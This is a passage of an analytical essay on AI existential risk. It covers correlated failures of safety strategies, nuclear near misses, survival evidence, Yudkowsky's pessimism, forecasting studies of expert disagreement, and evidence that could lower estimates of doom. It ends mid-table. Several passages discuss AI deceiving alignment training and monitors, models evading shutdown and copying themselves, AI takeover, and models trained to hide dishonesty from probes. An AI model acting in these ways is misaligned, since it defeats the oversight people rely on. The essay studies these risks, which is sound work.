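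Considering each story separately can easily make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose the world is equally likely to be an easy one, in which each story has a 90% chance of succeeding, or a hard one, in which each has a 10% chance. Each story then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances of failure gives a 6% chance of doom. But the chance of doom is 66% in the hard world and 0.01% in the easy one, which averages to about 33%, roughly five times the first estimate.

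The table avoids this mistake because each estimate is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. In the example, the failure of the first story makes it 90% likely that the world is hard, so the second story's chance of failing rises from 50% to 82%. The fourth story's chance of failing is about 90%. If either all the stories worked or none did, the chance of doom would be 50% and the last three stories would add no protection.

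Several things could make the stories fail together. Companies racing one another might lobby against a ban, rush their alignment work and cut back on monitoring. An AI good at deceiving people could get through alignment training and then fool the monitors. Sometimes one story's failure could make another more likely to hold, since rapid progress would rule out an early technical barrier but might frighten governments into a ban. Alignment techniques could also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques across seven failure modes to see how much their failures overlap. If all seven techniques failed under the same conditions, a company using them all would be no safer than a company using one.

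The odds are less comforting when a single failure is enough to kill everyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone into five, according to who intends it: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening, the total risk would be 41%. Here correlation would help. If all five would happen in the same unlucky worlds and in no others, the total would be only 10%. A survival story can also succeed against one danger and leave another untouched. For example, an AI that did whatever its owner wanted would be no protection against an owner who wanted to kill everyone.

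### Nuclear near misses

Nuclear weapons are the best example so far of people living for decades with a danger they made themselves. In October 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent four submarines to the Atlantic, and they arrived in the week the US Navy began its blockade of Cuba. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reports that all four had the authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking central command. American ships dropped depth charges on one of them, B-59, to make it surface. According to Nautilus, two of its three senior officers thought a full attack had begun and wanted to fire their nuclear torpedo at a nearby aircraft carrier. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced safely.

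The political scientist Scott Sagan found an American near miss from the same crisis for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots there heard the order to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. They believed war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

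On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alert.

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, contrasts such close calls with the common belief that nuclear deterrence has worked. Aghlani (2015), one of its authors, counts 13 times between 1962 and 2002 when somebody almost used nuclear weapons inadvertently, and warns against complacency about the record since 1945. Bennett separately lists 13 close calls involving accidental or unauthorised detonation, plus 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered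 it or might have done.

Petrov judged the evidence skillfully, but he had to decide in minutes with very little to go on. It was luck that the officer on duty was inclined to doubt the machine, because the Soviet Union hadn't made sure of that. A system isn't robust if it depends on the right person being there to break the rules, yet the Chatham House report found that individuals had several times prevented a launch, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", as the Taipei Times (2014) quoted it.

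Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, said that "plain dumb luck" had got the world through the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time, agreed. Hatfield, in the Armed Forces Journal, contrasts McNamara's view with that of Donald Rumsfeld, a later defence secretary, who credited victory in the Cold War to resolve and courage. Benoît Pelopidas, who also co-wrote the Chatham House report, thinks scholars have been too slow to take luck seriously. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he argues that their work is biased towards assuming survival. In an earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he reviewed why people are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises and found some of the reasons especially strong in France.

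There is a good case that survival took more than luck, because in a near miss something stopped the disaster. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. They didn't need an unusually brave colleague, because someone had given them a second source of information that didn't share the first one's fault. Leaders on both sides also had an overwhelming reason not to start a war that would destroy their own countries. Nautilus therefore questions whether it was all dumb luck and turns to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Holding back can be such an equilibrium if an attack would bring certain retaliation.

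I find this persuasive about deliberate attacks and much less so about false alarms. A leader who thinks the missiles are already in the air no longer has the same reason to hold back. Safeguards can also create new dangers. Sagan's best example is a B-52 bomber that the Americans kept circling over their early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the base, the crew could tell them whether the base was under attack. In January 1968 the plane caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, or one of the bombs had exploded, the result would have looked very much like an attack on the base.

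Surviving the 13 near misses is weak evidence of how dangerous each one was. If each had a one in five chance of leading to nuclear war, humanity would get through all 13 only about 5% of the time, so the danger was probably lower than that. At one in twenty, the chance of getting through all 13 rises to about half, and at one in a hundred it is about 88%. The record therefore does little to distinguish one in twenty from one in a hundred, although each near miss would be five times as likely to lead to nuclear war at the higher risk.

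### How much survival proves

Thirteen near misses in about 40 years is roughly one every three years. If each had a 3% chance of causing a war, the risk would be about 1% a year. That is only an illustration. Hellman wants to apply the methods of nuclear reactor safety to deterrence, but explains that a real estimate is difficult because an international crisis can vary endlessly in severity, while a cooling pump usually either works or doesn't.

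A 1% annual risk of disaster is easy to ignore because nothing happens in most years. But the chance of getting through fifty years in a row is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60.5%, which leaves about a 39.5% chance of disaster. Over a century, that chance rises to about 63%. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, people would have to keep the risk down to about one in 28,000 a year, which is why Cappelen and colleagues think oversight would have to be almost perfect.

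Fifty safe years are only weak evidence that the danger was never serious. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving fifty years is 60.5%. At 0.1% a year it is 95%, only about 1.6 times as high. By Bayes' rule, somebody who thought the two risks equally likely at the start should now be 61% confident in the lower one. Survival is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year, however, because the chance of lasting fifty years would then have been only about 1 in 200.

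For risks of extinction there may be a further problem. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the way a disaster can hide its own frequency by killing the people who would have recorded it. Let P be the probability that a disaster happens in some period and Q the probability that anyone survives it. Among the worlds where somebody is left to look back, the share with a disaster in their history is:

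PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of a disaster (P) is 50% and the chance of surviving it (Q) is 10%, the disaster strikes half of all worlds, but historians find it in only 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%, of the worlds that still have people. If nobody ever survives, Q is zero and every historian finds no disaster in the record, however great the danger was.

Our survival can be evidence against enormous risks, although some people argue that it is no evidence of safety at all because we could never have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man facing a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He wouldn't be there to think about it if they had hit him, but he would still be silly not to suspect that they had missed on purpose. Either way, surviving so far can't show that the danger is small, because even under ordinary use of Bayes' rule it hardly helps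 us distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.1%.

The shadow is also weaker for nuclear war than for AI. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed an enormous number of people but probably left some survivors to record it, while a superhuman AI that killed everyone would leave none. We also can't count the decades before anyone could build such an AI as decades of surviving it.

### Planning around a miracle

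Yudkowsky's best-known case for pessimism is *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. MIRI also publishes an abridged version, updated in May 2025. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. But he expects disaster because people have to find those methods in limited time and get them right on the first attempt that could kill everyone. Either condition alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

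Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could do something important enough to make the world safe. A company that built a merely harmless AI would still have to worry about what its competitors built six months later. His example of a sufficient act is destroying every advanced AI chip in the world, which he uses to show how much power he thinks the job would need, not as a recommendation. He thinks one success isn't enough if other developers can still take the same risk, because their number will keep growing and humanity has to survive all of them or stop them.

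Yudkowsky writes in the essay that "the worlds of humanity that survive have plans". In those worlds, he says, people started work on alignment earlier, and half of the would-be string theorists went into alignment instead. The people in charge look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. He sees very little of this in our world. He thinks the builders of an ordinary bridge put more effort into working out what might go wrong than the builders of AGI do.

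In April 2022 he went further in an essay usually known as "Death with Dignity". Some readers took it as a joke because it was dated April Fools' Day, but *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, points out that he had been saying much the same for months. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment and that people should try to fail with more dignity, by which he meant raising the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Every doubling of the odds counts equally on that scale, so going from 1% to about 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. Someone who sees no way to win can still judge that one piece of work improves the odds more than another.

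Yudkowsky was especially worried about people who respond to bad odds by assuming a miracle. A researcher might think, "My plan works only if alignment turns out to be easy, but we're all dead otherwise, so I may as well assume it." Then she learns that her plan also needs competitors to wait, and assumes they will. Later she finds that it needs government funding, and assumes that too. If these three assumptions are independent and each has a 20% chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. She is ignoring the other 99.2%, where a less ambitious plan might have done some good.

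He accepts that people may get an unexpected piece of good news, because everybody is wrong about something. But they can't choose what it will be, and mistakes don't usually make hard projects easier. When engineers misunderstand a rocket, it doesn't normally go further on less fuel. He thinks people will be able to use good news only if they have been working on the real problem all along. This is good advice whatever the odds are, and it applies to optimists too. Someone counting on a technical barrier is also relying on one particular piece of good news, even if it is a more likely one.

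The reply says that the strategy is right but the attitude is depressing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly can "play to her outs" by working out which cards could still win her the game and playing as though she will draw one. She knows she will probably lose, but she can still hope. Attitude may matter here, since a leading alignment researcher told the reply's author that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of every plan had hurt their motivation.

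Several readers objected that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's outs. One added that if an out might be "the next few turns will not be as devastating as I think they will", then desperate moves are usually worse than ordinary sensible ones. I think this is the most important point in the exchange. Suppose someone is 80% sure that humanity has only a 5% chance of surviving, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is 60%. Overall, she should put survival at 16% (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6). A reckless plan that made the chance 10% in either case would double humanity's chances if her pessimistic view is right, but she should still reject it, because 10% is less than 16%. Yudkowsky also opposes desperate schemes, and the reply agrees that most of them are stupid and unlikely to work.

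### What any plan leaves to chance

It would be unfair to dismiss every survival story that might fail as a hope for luck, just as it would be unfair to dismiss surgery that way. Every policy towards AI leaves something to chance, including MIRI's proposed ban, which depends on elections, foreign governments' decisions and whether inspectors find the right warehouse.

The nuclear record also shows that people can do well without a complete plan at the start. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link so that their leaders could reach each other faster. After the crash at Thule, the United States stopped keeping bombers with nuclear weapons in the air. Neither change made the world safe, but both reduced the number of ways it could be destroyed by mistake. People made these changes because they had survived the earlier failures and learned from them.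 Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to be possible with a superhuman AI that gets out of control. Christiano answers that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems first.

Over a long enough period, putting up with a risk is far more dangerous than working to reduce it. If the risk of a disaster stays at 1% a year forever, the disaster is practically certain to happen eventually. If the risk starts at 1% a year and people manage to halve it every ten years, the chance that the disaster ever happens is only about 18%. The risk is the same in both cases for the first ten years, so two societies that survived that decade would have identical safety records even if only one was on course to reduce the risk.

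## What divides the worried from the unworried

People who have spent weeks on the same arguments about AI can still disagree about the risk by a factor of more than a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried twice to find out why, first by running a large forecasting tournament and then by paying 22 people to spend two months trying to understand one another.

### The 2022 tournament

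From June to October 2022 the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these fields, and the rest were superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage process encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

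AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was much wider for AI.

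By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
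| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the experts by nearly 4 to 1 based on that result alone, although both groups had thought it unlikely.

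This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. People who generally expect rapid change will seem to have good judgment in a field where it happens. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology as well as in AI, and in green technology they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

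### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament results thought the two groups hadn't argued enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people they called "concerned" for a second study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The study was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

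The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, read introductory material on AI risk, and most questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (the foundation that paid for the study) and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study over the eight weeks, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

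After the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate itself contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group.

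The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse so deep that for a million years the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Disempowerment didn't count, so one concerned participant lowered their estimate after coming to expect an AI takeover instead of a catastrophe.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side had put them. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength, and three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. But 80 hours is far more time than most people give to a view they reject.

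Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers 29 scholars who completed adversarial collaborations on various subjects. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run new studies together, while the people arguing about AI mostly had only each other's opinions to consider.

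Twenty-two people are too few to show how opinion is distributed among experts, especially since the organisers chose them for disagreeing. The sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and the organisers expected every concerned participant to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy recommended or approved the concerned participants, so other worried experts might have argued differently. The groups also differed in profession and perhaps in temperament. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may be more conscientious, because they spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines. The sample is too small to tell how much of the gap comes from such differences.

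### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They picked 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour.

A good crux has to matter to a person's estimate and have a reasonable chance of going either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some event by 2030. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent with the averaging rule behind Carlsmith's bound, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25.

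The score measures how much of her uncertainty she can expect to lose. For a credence p, the uncertainty is:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and greatest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. After learning whether the event happened, she can expect an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231. On average, her uncertainty would fall by about 0.013, roughly 5% of the original 0.244. Learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it, so this crux is about a twentieth as informative as knowing the outcome itself.

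At least half of the concerned participants had a crux that good. At least half of the sceptics had one that would reduce their uncertainty by nearly 10%, though they were much less uncertain to begin with.

An alarming event makes a poor crux if it is very unlikely to happen. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they could expect to learn very little from waiting to see whether it happens.

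Several popular topics scored zero for the median member of both groups, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. Participants found much faster growth more relevant but disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would be higher if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and four thought it would be the same. The other eight thought it would be lower, in some cases because such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI.

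### Cruxes the two sides share

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
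| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael would end up further apart if METR found these abilities, and closer together only if it didn't, because Yael would then be less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's odds into a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, and calculated that the gap should shrink by about 5%, to about 21.5 points.

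Even that 5% depends on whose odds are used. Yael puts the chance that METR will find something at 31.5%. At those odds the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect Yael's own estimate to fall on average. Blake puts the chance at 15%, which shrinks the expected gap to about 20.9 points, because Blake thinks METR will probably find nothing and expects Yael to worry less as a result.

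Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or higher. That would move the median sceptic's estimate to 1%.

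Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mainly conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust become much more worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. Taking their worry as evidence is sensible, but somebody still has to react to the evidence itself, and a group that trusts only its own members can easily stay wrong.

People may also be poor at predicting how they would react. Concerned participants estimated the risk if AI killed people in two separate events. When they had ten minutes to think, their median estimate was 37%. When they had an hour for a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such deaths. One of them said 90% and another said 6%. Because so few people took part, most of the differences between the cruxes' scores could also be due to chance.

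### Four disagreements about AI

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would then need to surpass people at everything that matters. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics expected robots to improve slowly and some important tasks to keep needing people. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could work through computers or bribe and blackmail people. Events since 2023 support the concerned group's view of the speed of AI research, but they don't settle how much an AI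 could do without a body.

The groups were further apart on whether AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, 600 times the median sceptic's 0.02%. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. But the pessimists worry more about AI being indifferent to humans than about it hating them. Cockroaches are unusually hard to get rid of, and people have wiped out many other species just by taking the land they lived on.

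The sceptics thought that even an advanced AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. This explains some, but not most, of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave 1%, far above the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe, but the median concerned participant gave 32%.

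The last disagreement was about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected people to notice the danger early and stop it, while concerned participants thought competition would make companies careless. The concerned group seems to have underestimated how much good news about policy would affect them. Most expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several became less worried that spring because policymakers had started paying attention.

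### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction would be very surprising. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years is about to disappear, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people could go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

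These starting points affect people's estimates. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items, and each item has a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 8%, so the sceptic gets an 8% chance of doom and the worried person gets an 8% chance of survival, even though both used the same method and probabilities. They would have to argue about which list describes the world better.

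The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real systems doing dangerous things. Both approaches have sometimes failed. Many persuasive theories about new technology have turned out to be wrong, and people who expect the future to resemble the past miss the occasions when it doesn't.

### The next thousand years

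The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The outcomes included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making lives so bad that people rated theirs below 4 out of 10 on average.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
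| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

This agreement is much weaker than it first appears, because the list includes disasters from which humanity could recover. Two people could both say 30% when one is thinking of extinction and the other of widespread misery. Nobody has shown that people can forecast as far ahead as the year 3023, either. But the table suggests that many of the sceptics consider AI dangerous in the long run and disagree with the concerned group largely about when it will become dangerous. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

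The timing of the danger still matters a great deal for what people should do. If the sceptics are right, several generations will have time to study advanced AI before the greatest danger arrives, whereas the concerned group expects most of the danger within the lifetime of people already born.

### What public arguments turn on

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in well-known people's public statements. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into claims about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. An updated version covers episodes up to March 2026. They also used the models to pair optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and look for the basic disagreements that led to any others in each pair.

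The speakers disagreed most often about causes, which made up 40% of these basic disagreements but only 29% of all the claims in the arguments. Forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements and 11% of the claims, while facts made up 19% of the disagreements and 39% of the claims. Values accounted for 11% of the disagreements, and the speakers seldom disputed whether extinction would be bad. Truong and colleagues think the main division is over whether AI's makers design it, and can therefore anticipate and control it, or whether its abilities and failures emerge in ways nobody can foresee.

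These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but the study also used language models to identify where the arguments conflicted. Koçak and colleagues had found in earlier work that such models tend to attribute too many disagreements to beliefs about causes, which would skew the results in the direction reported. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and the arguments they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

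Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risks of AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AIs could contain the damage done by a bad one. LeCun also takes comfort from the countermeasures people have developed against earlier dangers, but Yampolskiy thinks that record is weak evidence about a disaster that would leave nobody to develop a countermeasure afterwards.

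## What evidence would make a pessimist more hopeful

Pessimists such as Yampolskiy take little comfort from humanity's record with earlier dangers, but they should be able to name something that would reassure them. By Bayes' rule, an observation should make them more hopeful only if it is more likely in worlds where humanity survives than in worlds where it doesn't.

A lot of good news is about as likely whether or not humanity survives. Polite chatbots, for example, are little comfort, because a company on its way to building a fatal superhuman AI would sell them too. But good news that is more likely if humanity survives could add up quickly. Suppose an observation is three times as likely if humanity is going to survive as if it isn't. Someone who puts doom at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, should come down to 3 to 1, which is 75%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would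 bring them to 50%. Someone who started at 99.5% would need five such observations to get below 50%.

### Four kinds of good news

The most direct reassurance would come from seeing what a model is trying to do. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside models, and they could demonstrate their methods convincingly in a blind test. One team would train twenty models and give half of them a secret aim. A second team, not told which half, would have to identify those ten by examining the models' inner workings. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, people would have a much better chance of catching a treacherous AI in time.

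Success would mean less if the methods stopped working once developers trained models against them. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander describes the future he considers most likely, in which researchers never fully understand their models but develop very good probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Developers then use the probes in training, which sometimes makes the models more honest and sometimes makes them better at hiding their dishonesty. The researchers stay ahead, but he admits that this takes a good deal of luck. A new probe that works is therefore only mildly good news, and it would be far better news if the probe still worked after three years of training against it.

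Good behaviour that lasts as models grow more capable would also help. Alexander sees some hope in experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave worse in many others. He takes them to show that models have a general notion of what humans consider good and evil, so that changing one part of it can change the rest. If that is right, developers wouldn't have to correct every fault separately. But the experiments also suggest that a small mistake in training could make a model worse in many ways at once.

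Models might behave well for strange reasons. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for real use. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motives might turn down chances to take power, but it calls relying on this "extremely dangerous" once the AIs are smarter than people. Pessimists would have reason to be more hopeful if failures became rarer over several generations of models, including in situations the developers never trained for and in jobs that give the models real power. Failures that disappear only from the tests developers use in training, or that return in a new form with each generation, would count against the hopeful view.

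A lasting slowdown in progress would give researchers more time, which would help if they used it well. Alexander thinks a worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could slow AI more than people expect. A slowdown would be good evidence only if it lasted for years and affected every leading company, including its unreleased models. A few disappointing products would be weak evidence, because they would be almost as likely if companies were about to automate their own research. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage could also end abruptly when new factories opened. For now the evidence points the other way, since METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

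Yudkowsky and Soares place most of their hope in an agreement to stop. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that humanity can stop, and that with a lot more time it could get into a good position to build superintelligence safely. Alexander estimates that if the United States decided it wanted a pause and approached China today, the chance of a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community would be 15%. China is behind, so it would gain from a delay, and its leaders have said they worry about AI. But China specialists in Washington describe it as a terrible negotiating partner.

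Even a 15% chance of an agreement would matter to a firm pessimist. Suppose she puts the chance of doom at 90% without an agreement and 10% with one, and had ruled one out. If talks began and she accepted Alexander's figure, her estimate would fall to 78% (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1). A signed agreement with working inspections would lower it to 10%. A joint declaration without inspections should move her much less, because governments that meant to carry on could sign it too. It should move her more if a company abandoned an expensive training run because inspectors told it to.

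Hope about an agreement differs from the other three kinds because it can help bring the agreement about. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this point in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024). A government that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back, whereas pessimism about the technical problem doesn't make that problem much harder. He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for being optimistic about alignment but treating Chinese restraint as impossible unless America is far ahead. Häggström considers this combination especially dangerous because it leads to favouring a race on the assumption that somebody will solve alignment during it.

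### Conditions stated in advance

Häggström notes that Yudkowsky became somewhat less pessimistic about restraint in early 2023, when AI risk suddenly became a respectable subject. The change was modest, but he made it in response to an event, even though his critics say he never becomes more hopeful.

Yudkowsky has been much less specific about the technical side. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he hoped for a miracle that would show some part of his picture of the world to be wrong, without saying which part. A commenter there explained why ordinary progress doesn't encourage him by comparing him to a man worried about ageing who keeps meeting people who say they agree with him and then propose to treat cancer with radiotherapy. Better radiotherapy is welcome, but it won't stop anyone from getting old. The comparison describes his view fairly, but he still needs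 to say what progress on the problem he worries about would look like, or nobody can tell whether there has been any.

Christiano's arguments suggest that he should be more hopeful if developers find a penalty for cheating that reliably produces honest models instead of models that cheat more cleverly. They also suggest that he should worry more if AI doubles the pace of AI research without greatly speeding up alignment research.

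Anthropic, which builds AI systems, describes three kinds of scenario in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In optimistic ones, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. These include training models on people's ratings of their answers, and having an AI criticise answers according to written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said it would then try to gather the evidence and warn others.

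Anthropic pointed out that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. If so, the success of today's techniques can't distinguish between them. Failure would be more informative, because if existing techniques stopped working on stronger models, that would rule out the optimistic scenarios and leave the intermediate and pessimistic ones. The company therefore said that people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

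In June 2023 Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's leading safety researchers, published a finer scale of how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with three steps in between: building the steam engine, the Apollo project, and solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science about whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Olah advised spreading one's probability over the whole scale and then looking for evidence that narrows it down.

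The table shows how this could work, with invented numbers. In this example, the observation is that researchers have found a way to remove a serious fault from current models.

| Difficulty of alignment | Credence before | Chance of the observation | Credence after | Chance of doom at this difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 10% | 95% | 17% | 10% |
| Steam engine | 20% | 80% | 28% | 20% |
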